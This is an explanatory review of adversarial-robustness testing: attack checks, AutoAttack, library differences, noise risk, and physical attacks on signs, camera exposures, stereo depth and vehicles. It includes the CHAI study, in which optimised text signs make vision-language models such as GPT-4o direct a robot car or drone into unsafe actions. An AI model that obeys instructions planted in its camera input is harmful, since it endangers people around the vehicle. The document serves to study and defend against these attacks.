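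An attack's success rate can stop rising before the search has found the worst perturbation. Croce and Hein ran projected gradient descent for 1,000 steps on four defended networks, with seven different step sizes. The loss usually levelled off early, at a lower value than a better search reached. A tester whose only check was to double the number of steps would have seen no change and trusted the result.

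Testers can check an attack by removing the limit on perturbation size, because they know what the result should be. With no limit, the attacker can replace a picture of a cat with one of a truck, so a working attack must succeed on every picture. Testers also know what to expect at some finite limits. Once the limit is large enough to turn every picture plain grey, accuracy on ten equally common classes can't exceed 10%. For handwritten digits, the typical ℓ2 distance to the nearest digit with a different label is less than 9, so claims of robustness beyond that distance can't be true. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against the limit until accuracy reaches zero. If the curve levels off at 40%, the attack has failed at large perturbations, and the tester has little reason to trust it at small ones.

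The comparison with black-box attacks is based on a similar argument. An attacker who has the weights can do everything that an attacker without them can, so a white-box attack should never do worse than a black-box one. Yet on all nine handwritten-digit networks that Croce and Hein tested, a random search that used only the model's scores did at least as well as each of three gradient attacks. On Mądry's network, the random search cut accuracy to 88.56%, while the best gradient attack cut it only to 90.57%. Each gradient attack had therefore failed on at least 2% of the digits even though the network could be fooled on them. The network still withstood all the attacks on almost nine digits in ten, so the defence isn't worthless. A bad result on one of these checks means that the test is faulty, and the tester has to repair the attack to find out how good the defence is.

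Passing every check doesn't prove that a defence works either. Carlini and colleagues warn that some completely ineffective defences would probably pass them all, and they ask testers not to follow the list mechanically. Croce and Hein found that even researchers who tried to follow this advice could overestimate robustness. They blamed the lack of a procedure that worked without hand-tuning for each new defence.

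### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein's answer was AutoAttack, the fixed set of attacks behind RobustBench's scores. It has four parts:

- **Auto-PGD with cross-entropy** is projected gradient descent that chooses its own step size. It starts with steps of twice the limit. At set points it halves them if fewer than 75% of recent steps have raised the loss, or if its best result has stopped improving, and then restarts from the best picture so far.
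- **Auto-PGD with a second loss** aims in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
- **FAB** looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
- **Square Attack** is the random search that did so well on digits. It makes up to 5,000 queries per picture and uses no gradients.

A picture counts towards robust accuracy only if it survives all four.

The second loss deals with flat gradients. If a designer multiplies every logit by 1,000, no label changes, but the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero. Croce and Hein's "difference of logits ratio" avoids this by dividing one gap between logits by another:

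DLR = −(z_y − largest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit),

where z_y is the true class's logit. The factor of 1,000 appears above and below the line and cancels out. (The targeted version replaces the largest other logit with the target's and changes the denominator slightly.) On one CIFAR-10 defence, the cross-entropy attack left 79.67% accuracy and the targeted DLR attack left 41.16%.

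Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack, which combines four attacks, on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the designers had reported, by more than ten percentage points in 13 cases. For the other model, it came within 0.03 points of the designers' figure, which they had obtained with an attack using 180 restarts of 200 steps each. None of the four attacks would have been enough alone, because each was weaker than the best attack on at least one model. The cross-entropy attack was up to 89 points worse, Square Attack up to 70 and FAB up to 59. The targeted DLR attack was the most reliable, but it was still almost 12 points worse on one model.

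AutoAttack and plain projected gradient descent still give noticeably different results. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a CIFAR-10 network trained with a one-step method scores 51.31% under 50 steps of projected gradient descent and 42.43% under AutoAttack.

### What AutoAttack misses

AutoAttack is the same for every model, so designers can compare their results, but it can't adapt to a new defence. Ensemble Everything Everywhere, for example, did far better against AutoAttack than against the attack Zhang's team designed for that defence. Croce and Hein called AutoAttack a minimal test and said it wasn't the ultimate attack.

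*Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a clearer example. The defence it attacks gives a ten-class network twenty outputs, so that each real class has a "dummy" twin. During training, the network learns to label ordinary cats "cat" and attacked cats "dummy cat". In use, the program translates "dummy cat" back to "cat". AutoAttack tries to raise any other output above "cat", and the easiest to raise is usually "dummy cat", which the program translates back to the right answer.

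The repair is to lower both twins at once. Yu and colleagues' attack works on the gap

max(z_cat, z_dummy cat) − highest logit of the other eighteen outputs,

which falls below zero only when the final label is wrong. On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, it reduced the defence's accuracy from the 58.61% that AutoAttack had left to 29.52%. More computing power wouldn't have helped AutoAttack much. On one version of the defence, 100 steps of the new attack left 35.60% accuracy, while AutoAttack, which takes about 4,900 steps, left 56.80%. Yu and colleagues write that AutoAttack "certifies" the higher figure, but no attack can certify anything, as their own result shows.

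*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) relays two other criticisms of AutoAttack, that its perturbations are easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution. The first matters only if the system includes a detector, and in that case AutoAttack is the wrong test because none of its four attacks is designed to avoid detection.

### The same attack in different software

A tester can choose the right attack and still use a poor implementation of it. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks, taken from six software libraries and the original researchers' code. The implementations were run on five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models, with some of the weaker implementations left out for ImageNet. Each attack was allowed at most 2,000 forward and backward passes through the network per picture, enough for about 1,000 ordinary steps.

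They scored the attacks by "optimality", which isn't a success rate. For each attack, they plotted the model's accuracy against the perturbation limit. A strong attack makes the curve fall quickly, leaving little area beneath it. They also built a best curve by taking the smallest successful perturbation that any attack had found for each picture. If a model has 90% ordinary accuracy and the best curve reaches zero at 10 levels, a useless attack leaves an area of 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the best curve leaves 3 and the attack under test leaves 4.5, the attack's optimality is

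(9 − 4.5) / (9 − 3) = 75%.

The largest differences included several for Auto-PGD, the search that AutoAttack uses. These are its average optimality scores:

| Test | Better version | Worse version |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ1 | 90.9% (original code) | 26% (Adversarial Robustness Toolbox) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 97.5% (original code and AdvLib) | 77.5% (Adversarial Robustness Toolbox) |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 | 95.9% (AdvLib) | 36.2% (original code) |
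| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 97% (AdvLib) | 39.1% (original code) |

Default settings explain much of this. The Toolbox restarted the search five times instead of once, so it used up its 2,000 passes before it could try smaller limits. On ImageNet, the original researchers' code used cross-entropy, while AdvLib, another library, used the DLR loss. The original code isn't always the safest choice, even though it did much better on CIFAR-10.

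The Toolbox's low ℓ1 score overstates the risk for some testers. Without a perturbation limit, its version still fooled the models on 98.8% of pictures, so it was mainly finding larger perturbations than necessary. Someone who tests at one fixed limit with no cap on passes might see a much smaller gap. Other versions were plainly broken. One library's version of an attack called BB succeeded on only 42.9% of CIFAR-10 pictures even with no ℓ∞ limit, which by the 2019 checklist is a fault in the attack, not the models.

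No attack scored 100%, so each missed some perturbations that another attack found. The best curve reflects only the attacks tested, and a better attack would lower every attack's score. Cinà and colleagues (2025) worry about what this means for regulation, since the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust. A company could pass a robustness test because its software library had a poor default setting.

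### When the worst case is not a likely case

All these problems make a model look safer than it is. Engineers who care more about accidents than about attackers worry instead that a successful attack makes a model look more dangerous than it is, because a search can find a perturbation that random noise would almost never produce. Rossolini (2026), in *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, measured how quickly an adversarial example stops working when noise alters it.

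The method starts with a successful perturbation and keeps only its direction v, scaled to a length of 1. It then draws random noise that leans slightly towards v and scales it to the same size as the original perturbation:

η = size × (κ·v + z) / ‖κ·v + z‖.

Here z is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every value, and κ sets how strongly the noise is tilted towards the attack. The pattern is pure noise when κ = 0 and the attack itself when κ is very large. Rossolini draws 256 such patterns for each picture and records the share that fool the model, which he calls the directional perturbation risk.

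As a reference point he uses κ = D^(1/4), where D is the number of values in the picture. For 150,528 values this is about 19.7. Pure noise is almost exactly at right angles to any direction chosen in advance, and noise with this κ typically makes an angle of 87 degrees with v, so it is still nearly random. These are the results for ResNet-50 with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, averaged over 2,000 ImageNet pictures:

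| Attack | Success rate | Risk near random noise | κ needed for a risk of 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 90.9% | 14.4% | 33 |
| Projected gradient descent, 20 steps | 100% | 3.1% | 165 |
| Rossolini's own attack | 99.5% | 17.8% | 26 |

Projected gradient descent fooled the model on every picture, but only about 3% of the nearly random patterns did. The noise had to come within about 67 degrees of the attack's direction before a quarter of the patterns fooled the model. The one-step attack fails more often but finds directions with more errors around them, so it is a better guide to how noise affects the model. Rossolini's attack, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the current perturbation, ranks first in the table partly because it was designed to target the quantity the table measures.

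The ℓ∞ figures probably understate the risk from noise of comparable strength. Among 150,528 Gaussian values, the largest is usually about 4.6 times the standard deviation. Rossolini scales the noise so that this largest value is 8 levels, which means a typical value changes by less than 2 levels, while the one-step attack changes nearly every value by 8. The ℓ2 tests don't have this problem because the noise and the attack have the same Euclidean length. At an ℓ2 size of 2, the risks were 20.0% for the one-step attack, 6.9% for projected gradient descent and 26.6% for Rossolini's attack. These risks are higher than the ℓ∞ ones, but the attacks rank in the same order and the gap between success and risk remains large.

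Rossolini also tried random noise, with up to 700,000 patterns per picture. Even when a single pattern that fooled the model was enough to count a picture as a failure, noise caused far fewer failures than the attacks, except at large perturbation sizes. If a picture survives all 700,000 patterns, the calculation used earlier for 1,000 pictures puts its failure rate under random noise below about 4 in a million.

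This qualifies Carlini and colleagues' argument that a strong attack is a good test for accidents. The argument holds when a strong attack finds no error, but when the attack succeeds, random noise may still be almost harmless. The 100% figure matters for a bank's face login, because a criminal chooses the direction of the change. The risk near random noise is more relevant to an engineer worried about a noisy sensor, though even that figure is pessimistic because the noise leans towards a known error.

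The model's confidence may help such an engineer pick out the pictures that noise could cause it to misclassify, though it is a poor guide to safety from attackers. Under nearly random noise, the pictures at high risk were mostly those the model had classified with low confidence. Large numbers of confident answers became vulnerable only when the noise was strongly biased towards the attack.

Rossolini recommends measuring this risk alongside attack success, and says that his reference value of κ is a convenient choice, not a natural constant. He tested four undefended ImageNet models and two for CIFAR-10, so the results may not hold for adversarially trained models. Apart from the slight lean, his noise also changes each pixel value independently. The study doesn't measure the risk from a shadow, a smear on the lens or a low sun, which change whole regions of a picture together.

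## Attacks on cameras, road signs and whole vehicles

Shadows, low sun and stickers on road signs all reach a driving system as light, which passes through a lens to a sensor that turns it into numbers. A processor in the camera adjusts brightness and colour before the model receives the image. Tracking software then links the model's outputs from one video frame to the next, and planning software decides whether to steer or brake. Any of these steps can weaken an attack, but any can also add a weakness that a test of the model on image files would miss.

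### Stickers on a stop sign

The best-known physical attack puts a few stickers on a stop sign. In 2017, news sites reported that such stickers could confuse self-driving cars. The attack first targeted a classifier, which only has to name a sign already cropped from the picture. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues attacked detectors, which also have to find the sign in the scene. Their stickers hid the sign from the detector they were designed on in 63.5% of cases, and from other detectors in 18.9%.

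Distance is one reason that such attacks are difficult. Suppose a camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels and the stop sign is 75 cm wide. The sign's width in the image is

1,000 × 0.75 / distance in metres,

which gives 15 pixels at 50 metres and 150 pixels at 5 metres. A patch of colour 2 cm wide covers four pixels at 5 metres but less than half a pixel at 50 metres, where the sensor blends it with its surroundings. A faint, finely detailed pattern of the kind that turned the panda into a gibbon would vanish. The attacker needs coarse shapes that work at many sizes and angles, and can find them by averaging over many views, as Athalye's group did for its turtle.

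A year after the detector paper, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system in a car. Other groups later reported successes, but each had tried only one model of car.

### Ninety drives past altered signs

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether these attacks work on cars people commonly buy. They chose three attacks that hide a sign from a detector and had already fooled models besides those used to design them: Eykholt's stickers, SIB (2019) and FTE (2022). Nobody had released the code, so the team rebuilt all three from the papers, with advice from the original researchers. On academic models, the rebuilt attacks did about as well as the originals, or better.

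The software in the cars was closed, so the team designed the stickers on two open detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars. It printed the stickers, put them on stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs, and drove past the signs at 5 mph on the roof of a parking garage, on sunny afternoons. The four cars were 2023 and 2024 models from brands among the fifteen best-selling in the United States. One recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed-limit signs, and one recognised both, which made five pairs of car and sign. With three attacks and two detectors, there were 30 combinations, and the team tested each one in three drives.

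An attack counted as a success if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. This criterion measures system failures, whereas the original papers mostly measured model failures, meaning wrong outputs on single video frames.

The attack never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations. It worked on all three drives in the other two, both of which involved the stop-sign display of the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the original researchers transferred their attacks between academic models.

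The academic figures were a poor guide to which attacks would fool commercial cars. FTE had the best transfer rate in its own paper, 89.8%, and had fooled an unnamed commercial car there, but it fooled none of these four. Eykholt's stickers had the worst rate, 18.9%, but were responsible for one of the two successes. One car's stop-sign display was therefore easier to fool than the academic models had been.

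Three drives are too few to say much about any single combination, since an attack that works half the time would still fail all three in one test out of eight. Wang and colleagues also claim that their results generalise to "at least 33.2%" of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure is closer to an upper limit, because it counts all the sales of five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four of them. Still, 84 failures in 90 drives are strong evidence that these attacks don't work on cars in general.

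The experiment couldn't show at which step the attacks failed. For that, it helps to follow the light into the camera.

### Scratches and flicker

A lens normally weakens an attack, but an attacker can also target the lens itself. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) describes an experiment with a stereo camera, which estimates distance by comparing the views from two side-by-side cameras. The researchers put a clean glass cover over one camera and a scratched cover over the other. Nothing in the scene moved, but the estimated distance changed. A stereo system needs both views for every estimate, so spoiling one is enough, even though the second camera is supposed to provide a check on the first.

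Cleaning up the image in software didn't fully remove the error the attack caused. By day, two of the cleanup methods still left roughly 30% to 45% of it. Training the model on scratched images also failed once the attacker designed new scratches against the retrained model. Adaptive attacks have defeated defences for image files in the same way.

Many camera sensors read an image row by row, so a flickering light brightens some rows and leaves others dark. Researchers have used this to draw stripes across an image, hide objects from a detector and fake the colour of a traffic light. These effects cannot occur in a test on stored photographs, because every row has already been recorded.

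### Pulsed light and the camera's exposures

Cameras also have trouble with scenes that are partly bright and partly dark, such as the exit of a tunnel. Many handle these scenes by taking several exposures of different lengths in quick succession and merging them, a method called high dynamic range (HDR). Short exposures keep the detail in bright areas, and long ones keep it in dark areas. The method relies on the light staying the same across all the exposures.

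In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) present FLASH, an attack that deliberately breaks the assumption that a camera's short and long exposures give the same brightness for a scene. They list 0.8, 6.25 and 50 milliseconds as typical exposure times for one type of sensor. If a scene delivers one unit of light per millisecond, the three exposures collect 0.8, 6.25 and 50 units, and dividing each amount by its exposure time gives a brightness of 1 in every case. If a brief pulse adds 100 units while only the long exposure is running, the same division gives 1, 1 and 3. The effect on the picture depends on the camera's merging software, which the manufacturer usually keeps secret. The picture may come out too bright or nearly black.

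A bright light can spoil a picture without being carefully timed, so the team compared the pulses with a steady light of equal strength and with randomly flashing light. The table gives the share of video frames that were much darker under the attack than under each control.

| Camera | At least 50% darker than with steady light | At least 50% darker than with random flashes | At least 80% darker than with steady light | At least 80% darker than with random flashes |
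|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 50.0% | 25.1% | 50.0% | 24.9% |
| Wyze Battery Cam Pro | 33.7% | 33.5% | 33.7% | 33.5% |
| Raspberry Pi Module 3 | 0% | 19.7% | 0% | 8.0% |
| Raspberry Pi HQ, without HDR | 27.0% | 30.3% | 1.0% | 6.3% |
| Three other cameras | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The clearest result is from the Wyze, a home security camera. Its typical picture had a brightness of 11.2 in a dim room with no lamp, 68.2 with the steady light and 81.5 with random flashes. Under the attack, the brightness fell to 9.0, so adding light made the picture darker than it had been with no lamp. In all ten attack trials, the camera turned on its own spotlight or infrared lamp, as if the room were dark. It did so in none of the 20 control trials.

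The Raspberry Pi HQ camera wasn't using HDR, yet more than a quarter of its frames lost at least half their brightness, which complicates the HDR explanation. Domeke and colleagues acknowledge that strong flashing light can also disturb cameras that aren't using HDR, and base their case on the extreme darkening, which was far more common on the iPhone and the Wyze. That is reasonable, but the evidence for a weakness specific to HDR then comes mainly from two cameras whose software nobody outside the companies can inspect.

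In simulation, the attack was weak in daylight, changing the picture by less than about 8% even at the closest range. At night, its effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 metres. Cameras that capture bright and dark detail at the same moment, instead of in successive exposures, should be unaffected.

The proposed defence compares the three exposures before merging them and discards one that looks wrong. In 756 simulated night scenes, it caught the spoiled exposure every time, never rejected a good one, and cut the typical brightness error from 60.46% to 12.60%. But the test was easy, because the simulated attack always spoiled only the long exposure. The defence can discard only one exposure, so an attacker who knew this would try to spoil two. The prototype also takes about 109 milliseconds per picture, which is too slow for ordinary video, though faster code would help.

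### Stripes that change the distance

After the camera has produced its pictures, a stereo system has to work out distances from them. For each patch in the left picture, it looks for the matching patch in the right one and measures the sideways shift between them, called the disparity. The distance is then

Z = F · B / d,

where F is the focal length in pixels, B the spacing between the cameras in metres and d the disparity in pixels.

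Attackers had used false matches before 2026. *DoubleStar* (2021) showed that two strong lights can make the software match one light in the left picture with the other light in the right picture, so that it reports an obstacle close to the camera where there is none. *DepthVanish* (2025) nevertheless found that most research on stereo systems dealt with white-box attacks on image files, and that effective defences were lacking.

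Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, needed only simple repeating patterns for their attack. On a striped surface, a patch in one picture has several good matches in the other, one for each stripe. Suppose F · B is 84 and a striped obstacle stands 7 metres away, so the correct disparity is 12 pixels. If the stripes repeat every 4 pixels, the patch also matches at 16 pixels, which puts the obstacle at 5.25 metres, and at 8 pixels, which puts it at 10.5 metres. A match at 4 pixels, two stripes off, puts it at 21 metres. Because distance depends on 1/d, the same error in pixels changes the apparent distance more when it makes the obstacle look farther away than when it makes it look closer.

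In theory, the matches on a perfect pattern would be equally good, but in a real camera small differences determine which match is chosen. An attacker can exploit these differences to control the error. The paper attributes the vulnerability to how the two cameras sample the scene into pixels and how calibration aligns their images. On the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, the patterns made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer than they were.

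The same weakness appeared in two classic matching algorithms, three neural networks, a second commercial camera and a system that combines stereo with lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The attack didn't require gradients or model weights. Switching to a neural network didn't fix the problem because the network still has to match the same ambiguous stripes.

Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, points out in the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) that a striped fence can also cause the same error, with no attacker involved. Most adversarial examples, by contrast, almost never arise in ordinary conditions.

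Bhupathiraju and colleagues report that the leading existing defences didn't stop the attack. Their own defence checks the similarity scores that the software computes when searching for a match. One match should stand out on an ordinary surface, but several should score almost equally well on stripes, so the scores can signal a possible attack. According to the University of Florida, the version for classic algorithms recognises repeated patterns and keeps the software from choosing a wrong distance, while the version for neural networks changes the models so that they respond differently to such patterns. The designers tested this defence themselves, and it is not yet known how well it withstands adaptive attacks by other groups.

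### Signs that give orders

Some newer robots and experimental driving systems use a vision-language model to choose their next action from the camera picture. The model can read text, which is useful when a road worker holds up a sign, but it may also follow the instructions on an attacker's sign.

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) studied this on OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open model InternVL2.5. In the first stage of their attack, a language model proposes short phrases and uses the target's answers to find which ones work. In the second, a search combines the best phrases with different colours and keeps the combination that succeeds on the most pictures. The attacker can't see the target's weights but knows the instructions its designers gave it.

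Choosing the words and choosing the colours both affect whether the attack succeeds, but the words matter more. In the drone-landing task with GPT-4o, the attack succeeded 6.3% of the time with well-chosen colours and poorly chosen words, 25.5% with well-chosen words in plain colours, and 72.75% when both were well chosen. In one driving scene, a sign with the word "Proceed" had no effect until the team changed its colours.

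The success rates in the table are for pictures not used in the search, except in the last two rows, which come from a small robot car and printed signs. "No sign" is the share of cases in which the model gave the attacker's preferred answer with no sign present.

| Task | Where the pictures came from | GPT-4o: no sign | GPT-4o: sign | InternVL: no sign | InternVL: sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
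| Finding a police car from a drone | Simulator | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving | Recorded street photographs, sign added by computer | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Choosing a roof for an emergency landing | Simulator | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle ahead | Real camera | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign beside the route | Real camera | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

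Some widely quoted figures differ slightly from the paper's results. Its introduction gives up to 95.5% for the drone's search, but the highest value in the results is 92.5%. For emergency landing, MotorBox's *Un cartello truccato può ingannare un’auto a guida autonoma* gives 68.1%, while the paper has 72.75% for the pictures used in the search. The 81.8% for driving matches. All three are best results, and the models differed widely. InternVL chose the attacker's answer in a third of the driving scenes with no sign present, so the sign added only 18 percentage points to its rate.

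GPT-4o was the easier model to hijack, and Burbano and colleagues suggest that this is because it recognises text better. In the robot test, it described the obstacle and noted that the car could hit it by moving forward, but still told the car to proceed because the sign suggested that this was safe. This differs from a sticker attack, which works by making the model miss something.

None of these tests involved a production vehicle. The robot car test used a real camera and real paper signs, but the team counted the commands that the models gave for the car's photographs, not collisions. In a separate simulation of a whole flight from approach to landing, the drone chose the unsafe roof in 92% of runs with a sign and in none without one. *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* (Ismail, 2026) concludes that the attack isn't necessarily a danger to existing self-driving cars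 yet. MotorBox adds that the tests used general-purpose models, whereas cars on sale use specialised systems. Both models are now old, and the results may not hold for their successors.

A filter that removed all text would stop the attack, but it would also make the car ignore the road worker. Accepting orders only from authorised people is practical in a household but not on a public street. Burbano and colleagues therefore argue that the system must judge whether an instruction is appropriate in its situation. One simple version would be a separate check that stops the car from driving into an obstacle, whatever the language model outputs.

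### Cars that remember signs

A car rarely acts on a model's output from a single frame alone. Wang's team found that three of its four cars store signs in memory. The team parked each car in front of a sign for one or three seconds, removed the sign, waited up to a minute and drove past the empty spot. The three cars behaved as if the sign were still there. Ordinary tracking software would have dropped it after about three seconds.

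A new speed limit applies only once the car has passed the sign, so the car has to store the limit until then. This storage makes it harder for an attacker to hide a sign than to fake one. Suppose a sticker hides a stop sign from the model for the first half of the approach but not the second. The attack succeeds in 50% of frames, but the car detects the sign in the second half, stores it and displays it, so the attack on the system fails every time. A fake sign that fools the model for half of the approach is also stored, so that attack succeeds every time.

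Wang and colleagues turned this into two formulas. They divide the approach into m stretches, each just long enough for the car to register a sign. If fᵢ is the attack's chance of success in stretch i, then

hiding a real sign: f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

showing a fake sign: 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ).

With five stretches and a 50% chance in each, hiding succeeds 3.1% of the time and faking 96.9%.

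The team then tested printed signs at different distances, using models whose weights it had. Eykholt's stickers always hid the sign at 25 to 30 metres, but only 10.0% of the time at 5 to 10 metres. Their average success rate was 56.8%, which the formula reduces to 6.6%. It reduces SIB's from 87.1% to 45.1%. SIB's designers had also made a fake sign, which fooled the model only about a third as often as their hidden sign, but the formula gives it a success rate of 87.6%. A tester who looked only at the model's results would therefore have worried more about the hidden sign, although the formula rates the fake one as more likely to succeed.

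These percentages are rough because multiplying the chances assumes that success in one stretch is independent of success in the next. A sticker that works at 20 metres probably also works at 19, so the formula likely makes hiding look harder than it is.

Memory also can't explain every failed attack on the real cars. Both successful attacks were on a car that keeps detected signs in memory. The only car that didn't keep them withstood all six attacks on its stop-sign display, so something else must have protected it, perhaps a detector too different from the two the team had used to design the stickers.

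The slow driving may have mattered as well. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres to a sign at 5 mph, and about 4 seconds at 30 mph. If a sticker has a 90% chance of hiding the sign in each second, and the car needs one second to register it, the formula gives the attacker a 10% chance of success at 5 mph and a 66% chance at 30 mph. For cars with a memory, a test at 5 mph may understate how well a hiding attack would work on a road. A bag over the sign, the crude alternative in Gilmer's critique of laboratory attacks, hides it the whole time, at any speed.

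### From a wrong picture to a wrong move

A spoiled picture or a false distance matters only if it changes what the vehicle does. The pulsed-light study partly tested this with its eighth camera, a comma 3X device running the driver-assistance software OpenPilot in a parked car. The display normally showed a green path when the road was clear and a red, blocked path when a traffic cone, a sign or a pedestrian was ahead, but during the attack it showed neither.

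The measurements don't show that the attack blinded the car to a pedestrian. The pedestrian became brighter and contrasted more with the background, although glare and a dark band covered other parts of the picture. The area around the cone lost at least half its brightness in 23% of frames, and the cone's contrast with the background fell by 90.8% in the worst frame. The car's control trials were run with the lamp off. Without the steady-light control used for the other cameras, nobody can tell whether the pulses or just glare removed the path from the display. Domeke and colleagues say they haven't established a failure of object detection, planning or vehicle control.

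*Illusion of Depth* reports a driving test in which half a second of attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used autonomous-driving framework. According to the University of Florida, the attack projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, which made part of it seem closer than it was. The team tested speeds up to 40 km/h in a simulator.

Sudden braking can cause a rear-end crash, so the planning software might wait for more evidence before it reacts. If the obstacle is real, a car moving at 40 km/h travels another 5.6 metres for every half second the software waits. Designers have to weigh the risk of an attacker easily stopping the car against the risk of the car stopping late for a child. A score for the model's robustness can't determine how to balance those risks.

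Adding radar or lidar helps in some cases, because pulsed light doesn't affect them and they may still detect the pedestrian. But they can't read a speed limit or tell a red light from a green one, and the car may also keep using a damaged image if the camera reports no fault. The striped patterns also fooled the system that combined stereo with lidar, so each combination of sensors has to be tested before it can be considered a defence.

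### Testing the model or testing the car

In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue, like Sinha's group, that AI red teams test models and neglect the systems around them. They write mainly about generative AI and base their argument on the history of red teaming, not on measurements of what different tests find. They propose testing at two levels. Model red teaming attacks the model itself. System red teaming covers a product from the first idea to retirement, and includes examining at the design stage how its parts might interact unexpectedly.

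The camera attacks provide some of the evidence missing from the paper. Pulsed light corrupts the image before it reaches any model, and a car's memory changes the result after the model has produced its output. Running AutoAttack on the sign detector would not reveal either effect.

Majumdar and colleagues also object that companies mostly test what they have already built, and argue that red teams need people from several fields. With HDR, for example, imaging engineers knew long before this attack that flickering LED lamps disturb merged exposures. If one of them had sat in on a security review, the obvious question would have been what happens when somebody makes a light flicker on purpose. Asking it at the design stage takes an afternoon, far less work than changing the processing in cameras already on the road.

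Tests on finished vehicles are slow and take a lot of manual work. Wang's team had to borrow or rent the cars, find an empty roof and change the signs by hand. Testing one car with three drives past each of 14 signs took more than two hours. The team estimated that 30 drives per sign would take at least ten hours, by which time the sunlight would have changed and spoiled the comparison. The whole study consisted of 90 attacked drives, compared with the 10,000 pictures that RobustBench uses to score a model.

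Safety precautions also make the tests less realistic. Wang's cars moved at 5 mph, the car with the pulsed light stood still, and the stereo team used a simulator for its higher speeds, so the results at road speed rest partly on calculation.

A test of the whole car can show that an attack fails without showing why. Wang and colleagues couldn't explain why one car's stop-sign display was so easy to fool, because they saw only the dashboard. Tests of single parts are better for finding causes, since a researcher can repeat them thousands of times and change one thing at a time. It makes sense to look for weaknesses in the parts first, then use a limited number of test drives to check which weaknesses affect the car's braking.

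Manufacturers are in a much better position to do this than universities. They can record the raw exposures, the detector's outputs, the memory's contents and the planned path during a single drive, and see at which stage an attack fails or succeeds. Wang's team reported its results to the makers of all four cars and agreed not to reveal which models it had tested. The maker of the vulnerable car can therefore look for the cause, but people who own that model can't learn from the paper that it missed the stop sign.
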